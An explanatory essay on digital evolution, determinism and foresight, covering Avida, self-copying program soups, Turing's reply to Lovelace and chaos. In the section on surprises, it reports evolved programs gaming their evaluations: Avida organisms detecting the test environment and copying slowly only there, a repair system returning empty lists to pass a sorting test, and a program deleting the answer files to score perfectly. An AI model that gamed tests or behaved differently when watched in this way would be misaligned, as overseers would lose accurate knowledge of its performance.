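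*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known Avida experiment, which studied how a complicated ability evolves. The researchers started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions were needed for efficient copying, and the other 35 did nothing. This ancestor could not perform any logical operation.

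Lenski and colleagues were mainly interested in an ability called EQU, short for "equals". A program performs it by reading two strings of 32 binary digits and outputting a third, with a 1 wherever the two agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For the short strings 0011 and 0101, the answer is 1001. Only one of the 26 available instructions, nand, is logical. It gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five nands, plus instructions that move data. The shortest program they could write for it by hand had 19 instructions.

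Programs that performed a logical function received extra processing time, and so copied themselves sooner. The reward for a function was a multiplier, which grew with the number of nands the function needed:

| Functions | Multiplier for each |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 16 |
| EQU | 32 |

The multipliers combine, so a program that performed all nine functions received about 33 million times as much processing time as an equally long program that performed none.

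EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded. Lenski and colleagues then removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once under every combination, so no particular simpler function was essential. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though those populations produced more distinct programs, about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions.

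There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of 50 instructions, and each population tried only a tiny fraction of them. EQU was therefore very unlikely to arise by chance alone, and it did not appear in any of the 50 populations that lacked useful intermediate steps. It did appear in almost half of the populations that had them. In the population that the team traced in detail, EQU appeared at the 111th change in its line of descent. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Most of the 35 had appeared earlier, and 22 of them were also necessary for simpler functions.

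One step before EQU appeared, a mutation destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two individuals ever had this defective program. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first program that performed EQU, that program could no longer perform EQU, so a programmer looking for improvements would have discarded a mutation that EQU depended on.

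EQU was only partly an accident, because the experimenters specified and rewarded the result and left only the mechanism open. They anticipate the charge that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions along the way, and reply that evolutionary theory requires this. The reply is a fair defence of Darwin, whose theory assumes useful intermediate stages, but it is weaker as evidence about accidents, because someone still has to explain why such stages would exist without an experimenter. Unrewarded abilities have also evolved in Avida, including a way of counting steps that *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* calls "initially a complete surprise".

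### Self-copying programs from random bytes

Tierra and Avida each began with a hand-written program that copied itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began without one. Its soup held 2^17 (131,072) programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a single program and separated the halves again. The system never scored, copied or deleted a program. A program changed only if it rewrote itself, its partner rewrote it, or a rare random mutation altered one of its bytes.

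The language, BFF, is an extension of a deliberately minimal programming language called Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Zero marks the end of a loop, and the other values do nothing when they run. Two pointers move along the tape, and two of the instructions copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's. The core of a self-copying program can be as short as this:

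```
 [    start of loop
 {    move the write pointer one place left
 .    copy the byte under the read pointer to the write pointer
 >    move the read pointer one place right
 ]    go back to the start unless the read pointer is on a zero
```

Both pointers start on the first byte. The tape works like a ring, so the first move left takes the write pointer to the last byte of the partner. The loop copies the first byte there, the second byte to the place before it, and so on. After 64 turns it has written the whole program backwards over its partner. If the program is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, the copy is exact. The example that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took from one of their runs is a palindrome.

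They ran the system 1,000 times for 16,000 epochs each. They could not easily test individual programs for self-copying, so they detected takeovers with a measure based on how far a compression program could shrink the whole soup. A soup full of copies of one program shrinks much more than random bytes, which hardly compress. Self-copying programs took over in 40% of the runs.

Three control experiments narrow down the cause, with 1,000 runs of each:

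- In runs of only 128 epochs, there were three takeovers. A copier present at the start would often have had time to spread, so few successful runs can have begun with one.
- When the team put one hand-written copier into the random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. In the other runs it usually perished, for example because a partner overwrote it before it had spread.
- With no mutations at all and a fixed schedule of pairings, takeovers occurred in about half the runs of 16,000 epochs. Mutation is therefore not necessary.

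By the definitions used here, the first copier in such a run is fully an accident, because nobody specified it and nothing selected for copying until it existed. The researchers hoped to see copiers and chose a language in which copying is easy, but they could not say which runs would produce one, or when.

### How likely was a lucky start?

The odds of a lucky start are easy to calculate. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a given string of five bytes has a 1 in 256^5 chance of appearing at any given place, which is about 1 in 1.1 trillion. A program of 64 bytes has 60 places where such a string could begin. The expected number in the whole soup is

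```
 131,072 × 60 / 256^5  ≈  0.000007
```

or one in about 140,000 soups. If everything depended on drawing that particular loop at the start, 1,000 runs would almost certainly produce nothing.

This underestimates the chance of starting with a copier, because many other strings also copy themselves. Two members of the 2024 team later helped develop a test for individual copiers. It runs a candidate program against random partners in a chain of five copies, and repeats this to see whether the results still match the original. With this test, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, found one copier per 29 million random programs. A soup of 131,072 programs would therefore contain about 0.0045 copiers on average, or one in every 220 soups. Their version of the language makes copying somewhat simpler, so the figure may not carry over exactly. But if one copier in five survives to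 take over, copiers present at the start would cause roughly one takeover per 1,000 runs. The observed rate in short runs, three per 1,000, is of the same order, while the 40% rate in long runs is far higher.

Most of the takeovers must therefore result from what happens after the start. A run of 16,000 epochs contains about a billion pairings, and each is a chance for one program to rewrite another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that this rewriting, more than random mutation, was the main cause of self-copying. Knierim and colleagues asked separately how the first copier appears and how it spreads.

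The experimenters found that when programs interacted, the first copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average. The next table gives the averages for programs that never interact. In the middle column, the experimenters draw each program afresh. In the right-hand column, they give every byte a 1 in 100 chance of changing in each round, which is similar to the rate at which interaction changes bytes.

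| How often each byte value occurs | Programs drawn afresh | Programs mutated gradually |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally often | 29 million | 440 million |
| As often as interacting programs write it shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Instructions make up half of all bytes | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 | 990,000 |

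Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search for copiers, since suitably adjusted random mutation is at least as fast. This corrects the 2024 explanation. But the adjustment matters for the question of accidents, because a person chose the proportions in the bottom two rows, knowing which bytes were instructions and that programs were 64 bytes long. With gradual mutation and no such help, the search took almost 90 times as long as with interaction. Among other things, interaction changes the mix of bytes in the soup, and programs drawn at random from the changed mix are 17 times as likely to be copiers.

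The second stage requires interaction, because a copier that never meets another program cannot spread. Once it starts spreading, its numbers can double repeatedly, and 17 doublings are enough to fill the soup. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the steps by which the soup joins short copied strings into longer ones. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. So the first copier can appear without a long chain of earlier improvements. Many short programs can copy themselves, the soup keeps producing new programs, and sooner or later one of them copies itself faster than the others destroy it.

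The system's builders could read every line of its code and replay every run, but their first explanation of why it worked was partly wrong. This counts against the premise that a builder knows, or could easily work out, everything that a program's steps determine.

### Follow-up work on copying and problem-solving

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether copying and problem-solving could emerge together. They used the instruction set of the Z80, a commercial microprocessor from the 1970s, and began with 2^19 random programs of 32 bytes each. They divided the programs among 32 separate grids, or niches, and gave each niche its own polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or a cubic. A program that calculated it correctly for three inputs always interacted with another program in that round, while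 one that failed had a 30% chance of doing so. The system never copied programs, so a correct answer only gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, if it could. In Avida, by contrast, programs could copy themselves from the start, and rewards made them copy themselves faster.

Over a million epochs, copying and arithmetic both appeared, eventually in the same programs. The first successful copiers were long chains of instructions that moved two bytes at a time. They filled the entire program and left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later, a more compact type took over, using a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and the number of solved tasks rose. When the team removed this instruction and similar ones but left one that copies a single byte, programs evolved that used it in a loop.

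Populations that worked on one hard polynomial in isolation failed, even when the experimenters rewarded partial progress. Populations solved the harder polynomials only when 5% of interactions crossed between niches, which let solutions to easy tasks spread and become the basis for solving harder ones. This agrees with Avida's 50 failures. As evidence about accidents, it also has the same limitation, because the experimenters supplied the tasks and only copying arose without a reward.

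### Did the choice of language decide the result?

A critic can object that the experimenters built replication into the instruction set. BFF has instructions that copy a byte, the Z80 has one that copies a whole block, and Ray designed his language so that programs could survive mutation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that in automata like von Neumann's, the cell rule is fairly simple and general, and the pattern itself has to contain the machinery that builds the copy. In BFF, by contrast, the host computer does much of the work of building the copy.

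*Computational Life* contains the best evidence for the objection. Its team also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. SUBLEQ can express any computation, yet no copier appeared in billions of executions. The shortest copier the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They then devised a variant that allows a 25-byte copier, but none appeared there either. Both soups could support copiers, since a hand-written one often took over quickly when the team added it.

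The lengths explain much of the difference. There are about 10^60 strings of 25 bytes, so even if trillions of them were copiers, a random search would have no realistic chance of finding one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also made a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. They think the length of the shortest copier is critical, though probably not the only factor, and they have no general theory of which languages will produce copiers.

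So the claim that self-copying is too improbable to arise unplanned is true of some deterministic systems and false of others. The Z80 experiments are good evidence that copiers can arise without a specially prepared language, since engineers designed the Z80 for ordinary computing. The researchers did make substantial choices about the programs' surroundings. They joined the programs in pairs, kept every memory address within the joined pair, and set the processor up so that one common instruction wrote into the partner's half. These choices show that self-copying needs suitable conditions, but someone can create them without knowing it, as Conway did when he chose a rule that turned out to allow glider guns.

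### Random numbers

Another objection is that these systems are not deterministic, because they use random numbers for the starting soup, the pairings and the mutations. In the HeroX version of the argument, this kind of randomness is what makes a program unpredictable. If the novelty came from outside randomness, we would learn little about deterministic rules from the experiments.

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which is itself a deterministic program. A toy example starts from a number between 0 and 15, called the seed. At each step it multiplies the number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it gives

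```
 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, ...
```

The list looks disorderly, but the same seed always gives the same list. Practical generators use far larger numbers, so their lists take much longer to repeat. Lenski and colleagues gave each of their 50 populations a different seed. Someone who has the program and the seed can replay a population exactly, including every mutation. Such a system, including its generator, is a closed deterministic program with a known start.

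Using a pseudo-random generator also answers critics who might suspect that the copiers were hidden in the soup's eight megabytes of random bytes. A short program and a seed produce the whole soup, so, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note, its shortest description is no longer than that program. Everything that happens later, including the appearance of the copiers, follows from those few instructions.

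Their runs without mutation support the same point. The random start was the only source of randomness, since the order of pairings was fixed, and takeovers were slightly more common than usual, which the team had not expected. Another of their experiments was not deterministic in practice. To save time, they let several processes run on the same stretch of memory without coordinating them, so the result depended on tiny differences in timing. They doubted that this affected the behaviour in any important way.

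Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't reveal the outcome in advance. After the Avida experiment, Lenski and colleagues could say that EQU evolves in a little under half of populations under the conditions they used. To learn whether it evolves with a new seed, they would still have to run the population or find some shortcut.

### Does the novelty run out?

The most serious objection is that evolution in a program seems to slow down and stop, while evolution on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers call evolution like Earth's open-ended. Ray made open-ended evolution part of his definition of life, along with self-copying, and believed Tierra had it. He argued that machine instructions like Tierra's can express any computation, so evolving programs "should be able to generate any level of complexity".

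But a language may allow complex programs that evolution never reaches. SUBLEQ can also express any computation, and its soup stayed random. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's dynamics as interesting but limited. In their own Forth experiments on a single long tape, copiers went on changing but stayed broadly similar, and the shortest ones hardly changed. Avida's organisms had nine rewards to earn, and the Z80 programs had 32 polynomials to solve. None of these experiments produced anything close to the variety of living things.

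In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) ask what a deterministic program would need to avoid levelling off. They describe a system by a computable rule, a starting state and an environment. They count the system as adapted at a given time if a short program can work out the environment from the system's state, as an animal's behaviour might reveal where its food is.

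They also need a measure of complexity, and one of those they use is sophistication. It divides a shortest description of an object into a program, which captures the structure, and data, which supplies the rest. Roughly speaking, only the length of the program counts, so a random string scores low because its description is almost all data. The length of the shortest program that produces an object would be unsuitable, because it is greatest for random strings, which have no structure.

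A program that simply counts upwards will eventually produce every possible string, including very complex ones, but it keeps returning to simple ones. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore define strong open-ended evolution as growth in complexity without large relapses. They prove that a system can have it only if no algorithm can list the times at which the system is adapted. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

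1. The rule, the starting state and the environment are fixed, so a later state can be complex only if the time at which it occurs is a complex number.
2. Suppose an algorithm could list the times of adaptation. Then anyone could describe the thousandth such time, for example, by giving the algorithm and the number 1,000.
3. The algorithm never changes, and it contains all the structure in the description. The position in the list is only data, and infinitely many positions are random numbers with no structure of their own.
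4. At those positions sophistication can grow only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the position, which is extremely slow. At position 10^100 this is a single-digit number.
5. So the system keeps falling back to low complexity, and its evolution is not strongly open-ended.

The same reasoning shows that any algorithm can correctly identify only finitely many of the times, because identifying infinitely many would be enough to produce the contradiction. This is compatible with determinism, since anyone can still calculate the system's state at a given time by running it.

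The theorem reverses the original argument by showing that if a builder could work out when a program would succeed in adapting, for its whole future, the program's complexity would level off. Complexity can grow without limit only if the builder can't work this out, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any program meets this requirement. The example from Hernández-Orozco and colleagues searches for ever larger numbers that short programs can generate. It needs a solution to the halting problem at each step, so no computer can run it, and it is not an example of a deterministic program with strong open-ended evolution.

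The theorem also assumes that the system has infinitely many possible states. A real computer has finitely many and must eventually repeat itself, so strictly speaking, every program it runs eventually stops producing anything new. But this limit is too far off to explain what happens in Tierra or Avida. An eight-megabyte soup has 2^67,108,864 possible states, and no run will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them. If novelty runs out after a few days, the cause must be the language, the environment or the population size, all of which experimenters can change.

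## The case that human foresight matters more than determinism

The builders of these evolving systems often misjudged what their own code would do. The counter-argument is that this failure of foresight matters more than the code's determinism. Turing gave the classic version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to a remark Ada Lovelace made in 1843.

### What Lovelace claimed

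Lovelace was writing about Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished building. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She said it could follow a mathematical analysis but not anticipate new truths.

Lovelace's notes suggest that whoever gives the orders need not already know the results, though people often assume they must. She stressed that nobody needs to work out a formula before giving it to the Engine, because knowing the series of operations is enough. Her example was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for it, but they disagreed about the sign of fourteen, and only 101 of the others matched exactly. She thought the Engine would remove such errors. She even considered inventing arbitrary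 rules and running the Engine on them to get results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she expected little from this beyond philosophical amusement. Conway's search for a lively rule is a fair example of what she had in mind.

Lovelace claimed that people have to supply the steps, which is a weaker claim than the premise that a builder knows, or could work out, everything those steps determine.

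The physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Lovelace's remark in 1949 and commented that it did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", or that could learn through something like a conditioned reflex. He thought it was an exciting open question whether anyone could build such equipment, but the machines of Lovelace's time did not seem to have these abilities.

Turing agreed with Hartree and took the point further. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage, enough speed and the right program it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine could think for itself, the Analytical Engine may therefore, in a sense, have had that ability all along, without giving Lovelace any reason to believe so. Rosen's followers would object that imitating a thing is different from being it, but the argument works as a claim about behaviour. Lovelace's remark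 then becomes a statement about what people knew how to program in 1843.

### Turing's replies on novelty and surprise

One version of Lovelace's objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that people cannot be certain they do either, because work that seems original to them may have grown out of what they were taught or come from following well-known general principles.

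Turing preferred a version of the objection that he could test, which was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him very often because he did his calculations in a hurried, slipshod way. He might assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget the assumption, and then find the experiment coming out differently. A critic might say that the surprise comes from a creative mental act by the person and reflects no credit on the machine. Turing answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a machine, a book or another person.

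A defender of the original argument can reply that this only shows Turing should have been more careful. Turing's better answer is his diagnosis of the objection. He attributed it to the fallacy that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this mistake. Someone who believes this will see no value in merely working out consequences. But working them out takes time and effort, and the amount varies enormously. Checking a voltage takes a minute, whereas following the R-pentomino to its end took more steps than Conway managed by hand, although he knew the rule perfectly.

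The steps contain the result in the same sense that the rules of arithmetic contain the product of any two 100-digit numbers, and a person can know the rules without knowing the product. The fallacy is easy to commit because "the steps contain the result" suggests that one could look the result up.

Turing returned to Lovelace when he discussed machines that learn. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, which Turing said was itself a struggle.

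A machine can be deterministic even though learning changes some of its rules. Turing explained that the basic rules never change, because they already specify how the machine will react to any history it might have. Learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid temporarily. He compared this with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change while it stays the same. So even in a fully deterministic machine, the rules that a teacher would most like to know may be ones that nobody wrote.

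### A small program that Turing defied anyone to predict

Turing also described a program he had written for the computer at Manchester. He used it to answer the argument that human beings cannot be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every circumstance. He separated rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, such as a person squeaking when pinched. Scientists have not found complete laws of human behaviour, but that doesn't show that there are none.

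Turing's demonstration program used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

An observer could not predict the program by listing all its replies. There are about 10^16 numbers to try, and at two seconds each that would take more than 600 million years. Turing suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for discovering a machine's laws. In that time an observer could collect about 16 billion replies, or roughly one for every 600,000 possible questions. The toy generator in the previous section is also deterministic, but it has only sixteen states, so an observer who has watched it for sixteen steps knows everything it will do. Turing's observer would need to find a pattern in the replies, and the program could be written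 to hide one.

Turing's paper describes the program without printing it, so his challenge doesn't prove that nobody could have met it. The challenge is also weaker evidence about builders than about everyone else. Turing had the code and could get any reply by running it, whereas an observer, like most people affected by a program, had only the replies. Although the machine was finite and deterministic, determinism guaranteed the observer only that the same question would get the same answer again.

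### Does it matter whether the machine is original?

A later objection to Turing is that Lovelace wrote about originating things, but he answered a claim about surprise, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for originality. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a gifted mathematician can prove an original theorem without surprising anybody.

The objection also includes a distinction between trivial and deeper surprises. A trivial surprise, like the one over Turing's voltages, shows only that somebody's calculation was wrong or incomplete. A deeper one makes people revise their understanding of something. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that led experts to reconsider long-shared strategic assumptions. On this view, even AlphaGo did not originate anything, because the move was one of the many that the rules allow, and the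 experts, not the program, saw its significance. To originate something, one has to challenge a community's expectations while remaining intelligible to it, which requires understanding those expectations.

This seems right as a reading of Lovelace. Turing came close to making the substitution explicit in a 1951 radio talk. He said that if a program did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

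It matters much less that Turing replaced Lovelace's question with his own when the concern is what a system does to other people. A program that wipes a hospital's records does the same damage whether its method is original or has been common among vandals for decades. The staff need to foresee that this might happen, so Turing's question is more useful to them than Lovelace's, even if he was wrong to treat the two as the same.

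The distinction between trivial and deeper surprises still matters because it affects the remedy. A builder who was surprised because of careless arithmetic can take more care next time. But a builder who misunderstood the whole situation may check every sum and still miss the outcome, because they don't know where to look.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The philosopher Stokhof (2021) holds in *Unpredictability* that any system, even a strictly deterministic one, becomes unpredictable in everyday practice once it is complex enough. His example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who could not predict the moves of the computer Deep Thought. For Stokhof, predictability depends on whether people can see what follows from a system's rules. His reflection is brief and doesn't say how complex a system must be before people can no longer do this. Kasparov also won both games when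 he played Deep Thought in 1989, so he could beat the computer without being able to predict its moves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, has used chess to explain how this is possible. A novice watching a grandmaster play a weak opponent cannot reliably predict the grandmaster's moves, because if he could, he could play just as well himself. Yet he can be confident that the grandmaster will win.

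A novice can't predict the next move of a strong player, or of one who picks legal moves by rolling dice. But he can predict that the dice-roller will lose to a competent player. Being unable to predict a system's next step therefore doesn't mean being ignorant about it. If the novice knows what the players are trying to achieve and how good they are at it, he knows a good deal about how each game will end, even if he can't follow the moves.

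Dennett's observer, who predicted a chess program's moves by looking for good ones, needed to be about as good at chess as the program. Predicting only the result takes less skill, so builders may have good grounds for confidence in a system even if they could never foresee its individual steps. But the predicted result may be unwelcome, as when someone playing a much stronger program can be sure of losing but still doesn't know which move to guard against.

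Foresight also depends on knowing what the system's steps tend towards. In chess, the rules define winning, and both players know the rules. But an automatic search may achieve exactly the goal a programmer wrote down without producing anything the programmer wanted.

### Surprises in digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected cases in which this happened, along with other kinds of surprise. The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who run evolution in computers. They received 90 submissions, published 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers, and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author. They counted an outcome as surprising if it differed significantly from what the experimenters had expected.

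Many of the anecdotes concern a fitness function, an automatic score that decides which variants reproduce. In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks to move over land. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like motions, but they became tall and stiff and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. Some turned somersaults to keep going. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

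Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well just by being tall, so he changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures then appeared to jump almost ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without the creature jumping.

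Charles Ofria had a similar experience with Avida, the system in which programs evolved the EQU function. He wanted to study how programs withstand harmful mutations, and to do so he had to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying, which let them pass the test, and then copied quickly once back in the main population.

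Ofria changed the test inputs so that they varied as they did in the main population. Copying rates still rose, because programs evolved to perform the speed-earning tasks only some of the time. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

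A score or a copying advantage selected for each of these outcomes, so none was entirely accidental. But the researchers, like Conway, had not foreseen what their own rules allowed, and Krcah and Ofria were each surprised again after studying the first failure.

Anecdotes cannot show how often digital evolution surprises researchers. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, and they have no count of the projects in which everything went as expected. They conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common. The stories do show that it has occurred in many laboratories and with many kinds of program, but measuring how often it occurs would require a different kind of study. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers, but admit that a survey would also depend on people's own reports of being surprised.

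They also warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was obvious once one knows it. The warning is fair, but researchers can also remember an outcome as more surprising than it was, and they may have exaggerated a story after telling it at conferences for twenty years. The collection's organisers also had a reason to favour surprising stories, since they wanted to persuade biologists that evolution in a computer is creative. The best evidence that an outcome surprised the researchers is therefore what they did at the time. Ofria redesigned his test twice, which he probably would not have needed to do if he had foreseen what he was trying to stop.

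### Foreseeing, following and judging

People can fail to foresee an outcome, to understand how it came about even afterwards, or to judge whether it is good or bad. These failures often occur separately.

Nobody foresaw Sims's falling creatures, but anyone who watches one can see how it gained its speed and that it isn't walking. Adrian Thompson, by contrast, got a result he had hoped for but could not readily explain. He used evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that would distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, which he could easily check, but how it worked was unclear. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because those parts had been influencing the rest through some subtle electromagnetic effect. Someone who knew only that the circuit worked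 would have had no reason to expect that it also depended on peculiarities of that particular chip and on the temperature of the laboratory.

Marc Schoenauer's work in geophysics shows how judgement can fail. He used an evolutionary search to infer the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, scoring each layout by a standard geological criterion. The search produced layouts with very high scores, which delighted the experimenters. An expert then said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept the layouts, because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The experimenters could not tell a good layout from an absurd one by its score, so they needed the expert's judgement.

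Outcomes that nobody can judge are harder to find among the anecdotes, as expected given how Lehman and colleagues gathered them. A researcher can submit a story about a strange result only after recognising that it is strange. If a search scored well without doing what was intended, and no expert could tell, the researchers would have recorded a success.

Of these failures, a lack of foresight does the least harm when people can judge the result quickly and still undo it. Sims, for example, lost some computing time. People who can foresee little but judge well can proceed by trial and error, as most of the researchers in the collection did. A lack of judgement is worse because people who don't know there has been an error have no reason to act.

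### What determinism still provides

Someone who thinks determinism matters can fairly say that most of these stories end with a researcher finding and fixing the cause. Determinism is a large part of what makes this possible. Researchers who have kept the program, its seeds and any outside inputs can replay a run, stop it just before the strange event, change one thing and see whether the event still occurs. Lenski and his colleagues did something close to this when they reversed a single harmful mutation and found that EQU disappeared. A biologist studying a wild population cannot rerun its past, and Thompson's circuit was much harder to diagnose because its behaviour depended on temperature and stray physical effects.

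Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion helps to explain the advantage. A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to depart from its design, and an error of conclusion when it works as designed but its output is false. An abstract deterministic program cannot make errors of functioning. So if the hardware is sound and the output is wrong, the fault must lie in the program, its starting state or its inputs, all of which people can inspect.

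In 1997, for example, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. He expected the task to take many generations, but he had nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. Some of the evolved controllers applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave the controllers perfect scores. This discovery explained the results and led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in other software.

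Determinism can also make it possible to be certain about what a program does. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a problem called the multiplexer, in which some of the input bits determine which of the other bits the program should output. The system evolved a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a scoring bug, so they ran the solution on every possible input, and it was right every time. They later found that it exploited the order in which the system applied its rules.

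A multiplexer with two selecting bits and four data bits has only 64 possible inputs, so checking them all is easy. If the program is deterministic and keeps no memory between inputs, this check proves it correct, because an input that gives the right output once will always give it. If the program made random choices, one correct answer for each input would prove much less. Checking every input becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, and for Turing's sixteen-figure program it would take 600 million years.

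Reasoning about a program's rules can sometimes replace checking its runs. Suppose a sorting program can change a list only by swapping two of its numbers at a time. Its output must then contain the same numbers as its input, however long the list and however many swaps it makes. The proof depends on knowing what each step can do. It would also hold for a program that chose its swaps at random, so the guarantee here comes more from the restriction to swaps than from determinism.

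A proof covers only the property that somebody thought to state. Researchers tested GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, on a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. It would be possible to prove that this program passes the test for every possible input, even though it doesn't sort the numbers it is given.

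Replay and diagnosis are also limited because they begin after the event. Another GenProg experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and with no files to compare against, the scoring function gave every program full marks. The researchers could inspect the programs to find out what had happened and forbid it in future runs, but they could recover the files only if somebody had kept a copy.

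## How small errors limit the prediction of deterministic systems

Researchers can replay a program because they have an exact copy of its starting state. They have to measure the starting state of the atmosphere, a brain or a pinball table, and every measurement contains some error. If the error grows quickly enough, forecasts soon stop being useful, even if researchers know the rules perfectly.

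### Laplace's claim

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described perfect prediction in an essay on probability in 1814. He held that the present state of the universe is the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the one that follows. He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and that could analyse these data. He held that this intelligence would know the whole future and past. Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

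Laplace's first statement is determinism. His second is a claim about prediction, which also requires complete knowledge of the laws, an exact measurement of the present, and unlimited power to calculate. Laplace wrote about probability because he believed that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from an intelligence that had all three.

Philosophers have since disagreed about how closely the two claims are connected. Karl Popper defined "scientific determinism" as the doctrine that people could predict any event as precisely as they like, and could work out beforehand how precise their measurements would have to be. He thought this doctrine was false. In 1986, John Earman objected to including prediction in the definition. He defined determinism to mean that if two possible worlds obey the same laws and agree at one moment, they agree at every moment. On this definition, the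 Game of Life would be deterministic even if nobody had ever worked out how any pattern would develop.

Stephen Kellert argued in 1993 that Laplace's picture has several layers, and that chaos removes only the outermost one, total predictability. Robert Bishop replied in 2003 that determinism and predictability can be separated too sharply. He thought Laplace's determinism does imply predictability in one suitably modified sense, though not in most of the senses people use. Their disagreement depends largely on how much precision we allow the predictor.

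### The prediction horizon

Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Let δ be the error in a forecaster's measurement of the start, and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time t, the error is about δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the two equal gives the prediction horizon:

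```
 δ e^(λt) = Δ
   e^(λt) = Δ/δ
        t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)
```

Because of the logarithm, *multiplying* the precision of a measurement only *adds* to the horizon.

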